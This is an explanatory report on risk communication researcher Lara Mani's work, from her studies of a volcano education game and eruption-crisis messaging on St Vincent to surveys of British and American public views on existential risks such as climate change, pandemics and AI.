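# Lara Mani's research on public perception of global catastrophic and existential risks

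## Who is Lara Mani, and what did she set out to learn about public views of global risk?

Lara Mani is a volcanologist and risk communication researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity as a whole. Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between the people who study or manage it and the people it may harm. Mani began with volcanic risk, where the audience is usually a town or an island within reach of an eruption. At CSER the dangers also included pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence, and the audience was, in principle, everyone. Within a year of arriving, she said she wanted to find out what the public thinks of such risks. She has since published a good deal on global risk and on communication, but relatively little on how the public views global risk.

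### From geological hazards to global risk

In CSER's interview *Meet the Researcher* (3 November 2020), Mani called her route to the centre "a little bit meandering". Her first degree, in geological hazards at the University of Portsmouth, covered landslides, earthquakes, subsidence and eruptions. She then worked as a geotechnical engineer on redevelopment projects around the UK before taking a master's in volcanology at Clermont-Ferrand in France. In 2013 she began a PhD at Plymouth on how scientists can talk to people who live near a volcano, which she described as the more social side of the field.

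When Mani began her doctoral research, disaster agencies were teaching people about hazards with films, comic strips, puppet shows and board games, but hardly anyone had checked whether these worked. In *Using Computer Visualisations to Educate and Communicate Volcanic Hazards to At-Risk Communities*, Mani (2018) evaluated a video game about La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of St Vincent. By the end of the doctorate she had become an interdisciplinary researcher and, as she told CSER, was not sure where she fitted in academia. She spent some more time in industry before joining the centre as a postdoctoral researcher in early 2020. There she did much the same job on a larger scale, working on a project called A Science of Global Risk to build an evidence base for how people present global risks to others.

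Mani has continued to work on volcanoes. According to *Lara Mani*, her profile on CSER's website, she has evaluated the public information campaign that accompanied La Soufrière's 2020–21 eruption and co-founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a non-profit that presses for better monitoring of and preparation for eruptions with worldwide effects.

Her biographies give different job titles because they date from different years. She was a Research Associate at the time of the 2020 interview. Mani (2025) listed her post as Senior Research Associate on her Bluesky profile in November. The University of Cambridge's undated profile, *Dr Lara Mani*, lists her as Assistant Research Professor at CSER, which appears to be her current title.

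### What counts as a global catastrophe

Researchers have never agreed on the field's vocabulary, so Sundaram and Mani (2025) had to choose working definitions for *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They define an existential risk as the potential for a hazard to cause human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society, either directly or through a chain of consequences. A global catastrophic risk is an unusual event with worldwide impacts that could kill at least 10% of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but from which recovery remains possible.

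Elsewhere, the same review classes existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, as much of the field does, rather than as a separate category. Under either definition, a catastrophe is existential if humanity could not recover from it.

The 10% figure comes from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, and today it would mean more than 800 million deaths. Sundaram and Mani call it arbitrary and present it alongside several alternatives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described a global catastrophe as one that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. In 2014, Baum and Handoh used no number and asked instead whether an event exceeds the resilience of the global human system. In 2022, Kemp and colleagues set the threshold at a loss of 25% of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems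 such as food, to separate unprecedented disasters from ones that humanity has already lived through.

The choice of threshold greatly affects which events qualify. Sundaram and Mani give two counts of Covid-19 deaths, about 7 million and perhaps 20 million. Only the higher count exceeds the 10 million threshold, and neither is close to 10% of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4% of the people then alive.

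The same difficulty arises when surveying the public about these risks. Many people would readily call Covid-19 a global catastrophe. A survey respondent who is thinking of Covid-19 is answering about an event that killed at most one-fortieth as many people as the working definition requires.

### Why people find such risks hard to judge

People usually judge a danger by how often it has happened before, but global catastrophes have almost no precedents. Sundaram and Mani name only two events that may have crossed the 10% threshold: the Black Death and a contested collapse in the human population in the Late Pleistocene, which some researchers link to the eruption of Toba in Indonesia. On most definitions, an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so people will never have a record of past ones to consult.

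Published expert figures for volcanic risk differ more than a thousandfold. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 10,000. Mike Cassidy and Mani, writing in *Nature* in 2022, put the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani present the contrast as a sign that speculative figures can lead funders to neglect a hazard. Some of the difference, though, arises because Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would end humanity's long-term prospects, while Cassidy and Mani were estimating the chance of the eruption itself, which most of humanity might well survive. People who saw both numbers in the news could not reasonably be expected to know that, and a researcher could not easily use such different figures to mark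 a survey answer right or wrong.

According to the literature Mani reviewed for her thesis, people who face a low chance of a major eruption tend to feel less at risk, have less desire to prepare and rely more on scientists to warn them in time. Perry and Lindell found something similar in 2008 in two Californian communities that face wildfires, earthquakes and a volcano, Mount Shasta. Residents were more likely to have prepared for wildfires, which can come every year, than for an eruption of Shasta, which last erupted in the 1700s. On St Vincent, where hurricanes and floods are far more common than eruptions, people also tended to put the short-term threats first. When Mani wrote, more than half of the island's population was under 35, too young to remember the eruption of 1979.

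La Soufrière erupts roughly once a century. If that is rare enough for people who can see the volcano from their homes to rank it lower among their concerns, an event with no clear precedent since the fourteenth century would presumably rank lower still. But this extrapolates from local hazards. Global risks get films, headlines and political campaigns that a dormant volcano does not, and these could make people more concerned, so the only way to find out is to ask them.

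### The three questions of 2020

In an interview with CSER, Mani said she was interested in how much the public understands about global catastrophic risks, how people feel about them, and whether they believe these risks could affect their daily lives.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test understanding against what specialists know, at least where the specialists agree. For example, they can check whether a person knows that a distant eruption can disrupt food supplies. But people may be frightened, bored or curious about the same facts, and the only way to find out is to ask them. The question about daily life concerns how distant a risk seems. Someone can accept that a catastrophe is possible and still think of it as something that happens to other people, or to people not yet born. Mani saw this in climate change, which she named in the interview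 as the issue that should top the agenda. She thought it was hard to make people see the consequences of their actions when they occur on the other side of the world, or out of sight in the oceans and atmosphere.

Mani called the study of perceptions "an essential first step" towards knowing which messages and tools would have the most effect. The reasoning is that a message has to start from what its audience already thinks. Someone who has never heard of a risk needs an explanation of it, but the same explanation is of no use to someone who knows about the risk and assumes it will not happen in their lifetime. Communicators therefore need to know which kind of person is more common.

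The agenda Mani described covered both public perceptions of global risks and the tools for communicating them, including a role-playing game about the future of AI that CSER was already using with stakeholders. Her goal for both was to communicate in ways that lead people to prevent or reduce the risks.

### Awareness, perception, motivation and action

That aim involves several steps that are easy to confuse. Awareness is knowing that a hazard exists and something about how it behaves. Risk perception is what people believe and feel about the hazard, including how likely, severe and close to their own lives they think it is. Motivation is wanting to do something about it, and action is doing it.

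St Vincent shows how far apart these can lie. In her thesis Mani brought together surveys that other researchers had made on the island before the 2020–21 eruption:

- Awareness was good. Of the households near the volcano that Armijos and Few surveyed for a 2016 study, 77% had lived through the 1979 eruption, and 93% of respondents said they knew where to go if it happened again.
- Perception was less accurate. When Crosweller asked residents in 2009 which zone of the official hazard map they lived in, 43% chose correctly. Another 36% thought themselves more exposed than they were, and 21% thought themselves less exposed.
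- Motivation was mixed. Many people told Armijos and Few that they would evacuate, but some said they would not, because they worried about leaving their belongings and property.
- Action was rare. In the same study 92% had no emergency plan of their own.

Residents of these villages were already aware of the risk, so a campaign to raise awareness would not have addressed what they lacked. Poverty may partly explain why they were not better prepared. In some of the towns nearest the volcano, between 43% and 56% of people were poor, compared with 30% nationally, and a study in Turkey after the 1999 Marmara earthquake found that money was a key factor in whether people prepared.

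Learning more about a hazard can even make people less inclined to prepare for it. Mani's thesis describes a study by Paton and colleagues in Auckland, New Zealand, a city built on a volcanic field. After an education programme, 28% of residents wanted to prepare less than before. Paton and colleagues thought that residents had learned about the network of instruments monitoring the volcanoes, felt safer, and so saw less reason to do anything themselves. The programme would have looked successful if researchers had measured only what residents learned.

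This is probably the best argument for Mani's choice to study perceptions before working on messages. The evidence for it comes from people who live beside a particular hazard and can pack a bag or plan a route. These studies cannot show whether one step would similarly fail to lead to the next for a risk like engineered pandemics, where a household can do much less.

### What she has published

Mani's publications since 2020 fall mostly outside the three questions. The largest group is about the risks themselves. In 2021, she argued with Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole that moderate eruptions could have global effects if they happened near "pinch points", places where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems are close together. Later papers with other colleagues covered the 1815 eruption of Tambora, the ethics of interfering with volcanoes, and lessons from an asteroid-impact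 exercise. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), which has Mani among its twelve authors, linked research on worst-case outcomes to research on how risk builds up inside the global system.

In their 2022 *Nature* article, CSER reported, Mani and Cassidy described a "broad misconception" that the risk of major eruptions is low. They were criticising government for the lack of public investment in monitoring and response, which they called reckless. The phrase "broad misconception" is the two specialists' judgement, and CSER's account mentions no poll to support it.

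Her work on communication comes closer. It includes the video game study and the evaluation of the La Soufrière campaign, both of which involved members of the public, and a comment piece. *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* (Mani, Barclay and colleagues, 2025) looks back over the period since the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, which killed more than 23,000 people in Colombia. All three concern volcanoes and the people near them. Her doctoral project also used focus groups with community groups in the St Vincent villages of Owia and Petit Bordel, held in August 2014 to establish what the video game should contain.

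Mani's work on global risk in general has drawn on the views of specialists. *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report she co-wrote, used published research, a survey of experts and consultations with them. Neither the publication list in her CSER profile nor her later co-written work contains a survey, interview study or focus group study of how the general public sees global catastrophic risks. The list is a selection that ends in 2023, so a smaller piece of work could be missing. On this evidence, her published work only partly answers the three questions. It provides some evidence of how well people on one island understand one volcano, but very little about how people anywhere feel about global catastrophe or whether they expect it to affect them.

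Her more recent biographies from CSER and the University of Cambridge suggest a change of emphasis. Both describe a search for the methods, tools and messages that raise awareness among policymakers, industry, civil society and the public. Neither mentions the questions about what people already think. She had called finding that out the first step, and most of her published work concerns later steps.

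Other researchers had also done fairly little work on the subject. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a proposal for research on how the public responds to these risks, starts from the premise that attention to extreme hazards has lagged behind the potential need. It asks about perceptions and the need for action, and whether people would put money and effort into preventing extinction at the expense of meeting basic needs or addressing smaller disasters that are also unlikely. It also allows that some people may be indifferent to human extinction or even welcome it, a possibility that Mani's questions did not spell out.

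## How has she tested whether risk communication works?

Mani's two main tests of risk communication both took place on St Vincent. For her doctorate, she measured what people learned from a video game about La Soufrière, and after the volcano erupted in 2020–21, she helped evaluate the campaign that had kept the public informed. She is also interested in scenario exercises, in which invited participants act out or write a possible future. Their subjects are much closer to global catastrophe, but she has published less evidence about what they achieve.

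### A video game about eruptions

In *Using video games for volcanic hazard education and communication*, Mani, Cole and Stewart (2016) describe how developers at Plymouth University spent a year building the video game *St. Vincent's Volcano*. Residents consulted about the game asked for it to show the island's past eruptions, especially that of 1979, and how communities had fared in them. The disaster agencies asked for the hazards most likely to come next: ash fall, pyroclastic flows (fast, hot currents of gas and rock) and lahars (volcanic mudflows). The finished game included both the past eruptions and the likely hazards.

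Players began with a three-dimensional model of the island, where they could find their homes and overlay the official hazard map to see which danger zone they lived in. They then watched reconstructions of the 1902 and 1979 eruptions, narrated in the style of radio broadcasts, and clicked through scenes that explained the three hazards. The game ended with a multiple-choice quiz that explained each wrong answer immediately and awarded a gold, silver or bronze medal.

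Mani took the game to St Vincent for six weeks in spring 2015, to coincide with the island's annual Volcano Awareness Week. The participants were 126 students aged 14 and 15, who had already studied volcanoes in geography, and 25 adults, mostly women, recruited with help from community leaders. The adults only played the game. Some students did the same, others also heard a talk from the University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre, which monitors the volcano, and one group of eight heard only the talk.

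To measure learning, the researchers set a written quiz before each session and again straight afterwards. It had 12 open questions, including what the volcano is called, why lahars form and which hazard zone a particular town is in. The second version had the same questions, slightly reworded and in a different order. Markers gave extra points for detail, such as the speed of a pyroclastic flow.

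The researchers also calculated each person's learning gain, which allows for the fact that people started with different scores:

learning gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

Someone who goes from 20% to 28% has gained 8 of a possible 80 points, which is a learning gain of 0.1.

| Group | Usable results | Average rise in score (percentage points) | Average learning gain |
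|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who played the game | 23 | 9.3 | 0.11 |
| Students who played the game, with or without the talk | 65 | 8.3 | 0.09 |
| Students who heard only the talk | 8 | 10.9 | 0.12 |

Most players improved, but on average they gained only about a tenth of the points they could have gained. Mani and colleagues report that 85 of the 88 players improved, but their graphs show seven players on or below the line that marks no improvement, so 81 is probably more accurate. Players also attempted more questions the second time. The researchers had told them to leave a question blank if they did not know the answer, so some of the gain may have come from players being more willing to write down things they already half knew.

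Students who heard only the talk did slightly better than those who played the game. Eight students from one session are far too few to show that a talk teaches more than a game, and the researchers concluded only that students learned similar amounts from both. The game took a team of developers a year to make. If it teaches about as much as a talk, it needs some other advantage to justify that work.

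A game could reach people whom no instructor visits, and the team hoped to put it online for free. But many of the adults needed help to navigate it. Those under about 40 finished in 24 minutes on average, while older players took 50. The older players' scores rose by 8.2 points, almost as much as the younger adults' 9.8, though there were only six people in the older group.

People may also find a game more engaging. The researchers judged this by watching and filming the sessions. Students talked about the game with their neighbours and stayed on task. Two adults took notes, and four connected what they saw to their own lives. In Fancy, a village close to the volcano, the animated pyroclastic flows brought back strong memories of the 1979 eruption for one player, and after the session many of those who had lived through it began to tell their stories.

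In 2016 the team had not yet compared the films of the game sessions with more traditional teaching, so they could not say whether the game held people's attention better than a talk. Mani concluded in her thesis that the instructor played an important part in engaging students, which somewhat weakens the case for leaving people to play alone.

The data had other problems. Only about half of the students gave usable results. The team discarded the results of more than a quarter of participants for cheating, often because they had copied answers word for word from the internet. The team visited 13 schools but could collect data from only six. One school had classes of more than 100, and another had no electricity in the classroom. If the students who copied were also the ones who knew least, the remaining results may not represent the classes very well.

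The 2016 results also could not show whether the learning lasted, because everyone took the second quiz immediately. For her thesis, Mani looked at what participants had retained a year later and reported that games showed "promise" for longer-term retention. This finding does not show whether participants had prepared for an eruption.

### What a before-and-after study can show

A before-and-after study questions the same people before and after an activity. The 23 adults had no comparison group, but their average score rose by 9.3 points within a single session. They are unlikely to have learned about volcanoes elsewhere in that time, and the researchers removed the results of the one adult they saw looking up answers online. The session as a whole therefore probably raised their scores.

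It is harder to say how much of the 9.3-point rise came from the game. The adults could ask staff questions throughout, and the first quiz had given them practice and shown them which facts to look out for. There was no comparison group of similar adults who took the same two quizzes with something unrelated, such as a film, in between. If such a group had improved by 4 points, the game and the staff together would account for only 5.3 points of the rise. If it had not improved at all, they would account for all 9.3.

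Even that comparison would not separate the effect of the game from that of the staff. The researchers would need another group who spent the same time with the same staff but did not play. The students who heard only the talk come closest. Comparing them with the players helps show whether the game teaches more than a talk, but not how much scores would have risen with no lesson.

A knowledge quiz doesn't measure whether people act on what they learn, however many comparison groups a study has. Someone can learn why lahars form and still not pack an emergency bag, and the Auckland programme even left some residents less inclined to prepare.

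Without a comparison group, a longer study provides even weaker evidence than a short one. In half an hour, almost nothing but the session could have changed what people knew, but over several months they also watch the news, talk to their families and, on St Vincent, see a volcano erupt.

### The campaign during the eruption of 2020–21

La Soufrière began to erupt on 27 December 2020. It slowly pushed out lava for more than three months, then exploded repeatedly between 9 and 22 April 2021. According to *An overview of the eruption of La Soufrière Volcano, St Vincent 2020–21* (Robertson, Barclay and colleagues, 2023), about 16,000 people evacuated the northern third of the island, and the eruption killed nobody.

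The Seismic Research Centre had a major role in telling the public about the danger. Its staff would normally have visited schools and held community meetings, but Covid-19 restrictions prevented this, so the campaign relied heavily on social media, television and radio.

In August 2021 the centre and the University of Cambridge surveyed people on St Vincent to find out how well the campaign had worked. Noel (2021) reported in *The University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre is conducting a survey* that the exercise had three components, including interviews with specific stakeholders. Mani was later a runner-up in a Cambridge award for research impact for her collaboration with the centre. Local partners and community leaders supported the research team, according to CSER's announcement, *Lara Mani awarded Runner-up in the Vice-Chancellor's Research Impact and Engagement Awards*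 (2022).

In *Evaluating the crisis communications campaign during the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière, St Vincent*, Mani, Edwards and colleagues (2023) found that radio was the most important tool for reaching the general population, but that people passing information to one another mattered more in the communities most exposed to the volcano. The Red Cross and local disaster preparedness groups were instrumental in getting information to vulnerable residents and coordinating the evacuation.

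Mani, Edwards and colleagues also thought that the campaign had probably missed some of the people who most needed it: the elderly, children, people who read poorly and people with limited internet access. They present this as their own judgement, and it is plausible for a campaign that depended so much on social media, though people who read poorly should have had less trouble with radio.

Stacey Edwards, the evaluation's second author, managed outreach and education at the Seismic Research Centre, so the team was partly assessing its own work. This is a reason for caution about the results because residents may be more polite to insiders, although insiders also know what a campaign was trying to do. The team did criticize its own reach, which suggests that it was not simply looking for praise.

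Evacuees did not begin to go home until 15 September, so many were still displaced during the fieldwork. The explosions were recent enough to remember clearly, but people also had to recall which sources they had used as far back as the previous December.

Robertson and colleagues note that a separate study by Graham and colleagues reached the same conclusions about radio and personal contact. The two studies are not fully independent, however, because three of Mani's four co-authors worked on both.

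Evidence that a message reached people does not show that they understood it, trusted it or acted on it. In *On message*, an article from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk agency, the official La Fleur Quammie says that many people in the danger zone had packed before the explosions began, and she credits months of awareness-raising and broadcasts. Quammie coordinated a team in the emergency shelters, so she could see who arrived prepared, but she was less well placed to know why they had done so.

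Several other things could have persuaded people to pack. The volcano had been visibly active for months. The scientists monitoring it recognised the change to explosive activity just in time for an evacuation to begin before the first explosion. Schools and communities had had years of volcano education, including the annual awareness weeks. *The UWI Seismic Research Centre's Response to the 2020–2021 La Soufrière Eruption* (2026), a case study for the international volcanology association IAVCEI, treats risk knowledge, warnings and preparedness as parts of one early warning chain. If the chain worked as a whole, it is very hard to isolate what the 2020–21 messages contributed, because no similar population went through the eruption without them.

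Other research during the crisis suggests that people needed more than warnings and explanations of hazards such as pyroclastic flows. Ferdinand and Badenock, whose work Robertson and colleagues summarise, found that residents of the two most dangerous zones were willing to leave if they had the right information beforehand. They worried about the security of their houses, land and animals, and about having food and somewhere to stay.

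Thousands of people evacuated even though 92% of the households surveyed earlier near the volcano had no emergency plan. Household plans may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do once the danger is obvious and others are organising transport and shelter.

### Role-playing and branching stories

At CSER, Mani set out to study Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Teams play the leaders of rival governments and technology companies. In each round they choose which AI research to fund and which policies to adopt, and they may bargain with one another or keep their plans secret. The facilitators then determine the outcomes, partly by rolling dice, and the teams face the consequences in the next round. Afterwards everyone discusses how the game's future came about.

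In 2020, Mani aimed to find out how well the game engaged stakeholders in conversations about AI safety and ethics, and whether it affected their later decisions. The selected publications on her CSER profile, which run to 2023, do not include an evaluation of the game.

Her question about decisions would be much harder to answer than whether students learned what a lahar is. A civil servant might read dozens of reports between playing the game and advising a minister months later, which would make the game's effect hard to isolate. Asking players straight afterwards whether the game had changed their minds would mostly measure enthusiasm. A better test would give a larger group of officials the same policy problem, have a randomly chosen half play the game, and then give everyone another problem some months later. Even this would measure only hypothetical decisions, and few organisations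 could spare enough senior people to take part.

ParEvo is a scenario exercise with no teams or dice. Rick Davies, a specialist in evaluation, devised it as an online method for groups to explore possible futures:

1. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph.
2. Each participant adds a paragraph that says what happens next.
3. In the following round, each participant chooses one of the existing storylines, which may be someone else's, and continues it.
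4. A storyline branches when several people continue it, and dies out when nobody does.
5. At the end, the participants compare the surviving storylines, for example by judging which is most likely and which they would most like to see.

The exercise leaves a full record of what people wrote and which ideas they took up. A researcher could use it to see, for instance, whether a group keeps imagining that governments will respond competently to a pandemic. But people may continue a storyline because it is dramatic or because they enjoyed the previous paragraph, so the record doesn't directly measure what they expect to happen.

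Mani also co-wrote *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (2022) with nine others. The paper draws lessons from an asteroid-impact scenario at the 7th Planetary Defense Conference and, as the title suggests, is about how prepared institutions are. An exercise can expose a gap in emergency planning without changing any participant's mind, so exposing one is not evidence that the exercise works as risk communication.

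### From St Vincent to the rest of the world

The people Mani studied on St Vincent differ from the general public in ways that probably affected the results. Players of the game could find their own homes on a hazard map, and the strongest reactions the researchers observed came from players who remembered the last eruption. A game about an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could not draw on such memories, although people who lived through Covid-19 would bring some relevant experience to a pandemic game.

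In her thesis, Mani included students in the UK, who do not live near an active volcano, to compare them with students on St Vincent. Of her published tests, this comes closest to testing whether a method works on people who are not themselves at risk. But the UK students were still learning about a well-understood hazard with a documented history, not one that nobody has experienced.

The findings about radio and word of mouth may carry over better, depending on why people relied on them. The people nearest La Soufrière were the most exposed to it and, as Robertson and colleagues note, among the most marginalised on the island, with poorer access to services and often a strong sense of community. If they relied on one another because the danger was close, the finding has no obvious equivalent for a risk that threatens everyone. If they did so because they were poorly connected and knew their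 neighbours well, it should apply to similar communities elsewhere, whatever the hazard. The evaluation cannot separate these explanations because the same villages were both exposed and marginalised.

The evacuation is the result least likely to carry over to global risks. Residents knew what they had to do, could do it within hours and had shelters to go to. Few global risks come with such a clear action for the public to take. A person who becomes worried about AI might vote differently, write to a politician or change career, but none of these would make them safe immediately, as leaving a danger zone does.

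Scenario exercises have the opposite problem, since they address the right risks but the participants don't represent the public. Someone who accepts an invitation to spend a day on the future of AI is probably already interested in it, and may know far more about it than most voters. That matters less for Mani's original purpose, which was to influence the stakeholders themselves, but it makes their reactions a poor guide to how the public would respond.

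## What does she say about awareness, fatalism and trust, and do surveys agree?

Mani has not published a survey of how the public sees global risks, but in interviews she has given her own judgements as a specialist. Other researchers have collected evidence on several of these judgements in Britain, the United States and New Zealand, though their questions rarely match her claims exactly.

### Her judgements in 2020 and 2023

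In October 2020, in the 21st Talks Podcast's *Communicating Existential Threats with Dr. Lara Mani* (2020), Mani and the host, Coleman Snell, spent more than an hour on how to talk about climate change, AI and volcanic eruptions with the public, politicians and business people. Her most specific claims about the public date from June 2023, when she appeared on another podcast with two CSER colleagues, the astronomer Martin Rees and the nuclear weapons specialist Paul Ingram. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees* (2023), a summary of that episode, she made four main points:

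- Many people do not feel the immediate consequences of climate change and see it as a distant problem, so it is hard to win widespread concern and action.
- If people are to take risks seriously, their motivation has to switch from extrinsic to intrinsic. Extrinsic motivation comes from outside, for example from rewards, fines or social pressure. Intrinsic motivation comes from a person's own interests and values.
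- The first step is to build awareness, especially among people who govern and make policy.
- Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine had put such risks "on the table", and the public was "getting better in understanding of what these risks are".

Mani did not mention fatalism or trust in these published remarks, or in her 2020 interview with CSER. She told the podcast that she was "pretty hopeful", but she was describing her own outlook, not the public's.

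### Which risks come to mind

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) measured awareness for the research group Rethink Priorities by asking people to name risks without giving them a list. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the answers into categories with the help of a language model, checked the results by hand, and weighted them to match the adult population.

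Climate change was named most often (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid impacts (25%). Only 9% named AI. So most people could readily name several of the dangers that CSER studies.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. When the polling company YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. Elsey and Moss say the difference may arise because people don't think of AI until someone suggests it, or because they think of it but feel silly writing it down. Neither format measures how likely people think the danger is. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

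The 9% figure is more than two years old, and awareness of AI risk has probably grown since. Otto, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about extinction risk from AI, reported four American surveys that used a similar open question. The share who named AI among their top three causes rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. Each survey recruited about 300 people online. The last increase is larger than chance would usually produce with samples of that size, but the increase from 12% to 15% is not. Otto calls the method rough because some participants did not take the questions seriously, and puts more weight on the trend than on the 24%.

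Elsey and Moss had no separate category for volcanoes, so they presumably counted any mention of an eruption under natural disasters, which only 10% of people named. This weakly supports Mani and Cassidy's view that people underrate the risk of major eruptions. The support is weak because the question was about extinction, and a person could correctly believe that an eruption would be disastrous without thinking it would kill everyone.

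### Whether the risks seem distant

British evidence only partly fits Mani's claim that climate change seems remote. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered 10,791 adults in spring 2026. Asked about their own area in the next two years, 42% thought heat severe enough to cause health problems or disrupt transport was likely, and 32% expected flooding that might force people to evacuate. Half said such a flood would have a large impact on them personally, up from 43% a year earlier.

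Many people therefore expect dangerous weather near home soon. But the questions were about weather, and someone can expect a flood without connecting it to climate change. The 58% who named climate change as a possible cause of extinction do not contradict Mani either, because they were asked about the next hundred years. A direct test would ask the same people when and where they expect climate change to do harm, and whether they expect it to harm them.

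For AI, there is better evidence that personal relevance matters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

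Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with information that has no connection to their own lives. The last explanation is close to Mani's point about climate change. The test measured only which messages people preferred, so it cannot establish which explanation is right.

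Another limit of the method is that when people must choose between messages, one theme will always come top, even if none of the messages would get anyone to sign anything. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

Several of the researchers also have a stake in the subject because they work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation of AI, and the paper is openly a guide to mobilising people. This gives them a reason to overstate how much the public can be swayed, but less obviously a reason to favour messages about jobs over messages about extinction, which they consider a serious danger. A bigger problem is that three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, lowered the whole score for mental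 health, and different messages on extinction might have done better.

### What one evening can change

A longer presentation can raise estimates of existential risk, at least among people who choose to attend. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

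Attendees were surveyed before and after the event on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because attendees chose from only seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

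People who were fairly new to the arguments changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard a little about them raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The attendees were very different from the public. They had come to an evening event with an alarming title, and before it began 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. The analysis includes only about half of the roughly 180 attendees, and just one of them had heard nothing about the subject before. One of the two authors gave the talk. As with Mani's video game, everyone answered again immediately afterwards and there was no comparison group. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after such a talk.

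The result complicates the case against talking about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message, but the least experienced people at Harvard responded to it most. Both findings could be true if an hour of argument works where one sentence does not, or if the newcomers at Harvard were unusually open to persuasion. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to invite a random sample of the public, including people who would never have bought a ticket.

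Kestin and Soares also measured what attendees believed, not how motivated they were. Nobody checked whether attendees later wrote to a politician or gave money. A higher estimate is also not necessarily more accurate.

### From awareness to action

The UK government's surveys allow a rough test of Mani's view that awareness comes first. In March and April 2025, 10,536 adults answered the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025*. The second survey, a year later, included many of the same questions. Both used online panels, with quotas and weighting to match the UK population. The table's third row is calculated from the two above it.

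| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled seeing or hearing advice on preparing for emergencies in the past year | 19% | 23% |
| Acted on the advice, among those who recalled it and where they had come across it | 63% | 56% |
| Acted on the advice, as a rough share of all adults | 12% | 13% |
| Felt their household was largely or totally prepared | 13% | 13% |

More people had heard advice in 2026, but a smaller proportion of them acted on it, so the share of all adults who acted barely changed. Those who first heard the advice that year may have been less interested to begin with.

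Among people who had not done more to prepare in 2026, 29% said they lacked the money, 25% said they did not want supplies to go out of date, and 23% said they did not know enough about what to do. Better information would directly help only the last group. The situation was similar on St Vincent, where people near the volcano knew about the danger and where to go, but few had an emergency plan.

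None of this refutes Mani, who called awareness the first step, not the only one. People can hardly act on advice that has not reached them, and in 2026, 69% of British adults said they had not come across any in the past year. But if money is the main obstacle for some households, neither awareness nor a change in motivation will be enough for them.

None of these researchers has tested her claim about intrinsic motivation. They asked people what they had done, what they would support or which message they found compelling, but not whether their reasons came from their own values or from outside pressure. Someone who stores water because they enjoy being self-reliant would give the same answer as someone who does it because a partner insists. Researchers could test the claim by offering one group a small payment to prepare and inviting another to connect preparation with something they care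 about, then visiting both a year after the payments ended. If Mani is right, more of the second group should still be prepared.

### After Covid-19 and the invasion of Ukraine

Mani claimed that these crises had put global risks on the agenda and that the public understood the risks better. In 2025, Sundaram and Mani repeated part of the first claim, writing that the pandemic and the war had spurred greater attention to global catastrophic and existential risks in national and international risk forums. Those forums are meetings of officials and specialists, so the statement does not support the claim about the public.

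There is little evidence of how Covid-19 affected public views because the surveys described here all began after the pandemic. In 2024, 37% of British adults named pandemics as a possible cause of extinction, but there is no matching figure from 2019 to show whether Covid-19 had raised that share.

The Cabinet Office found that the share of people who thought war was likely to affect their local area within two years rose from 19% in spring 2025 to 28% in spring 2026, the largest increase for any emergency in the survey. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, so later events must explain much of the increase, which Mani could not have known about in 2023.

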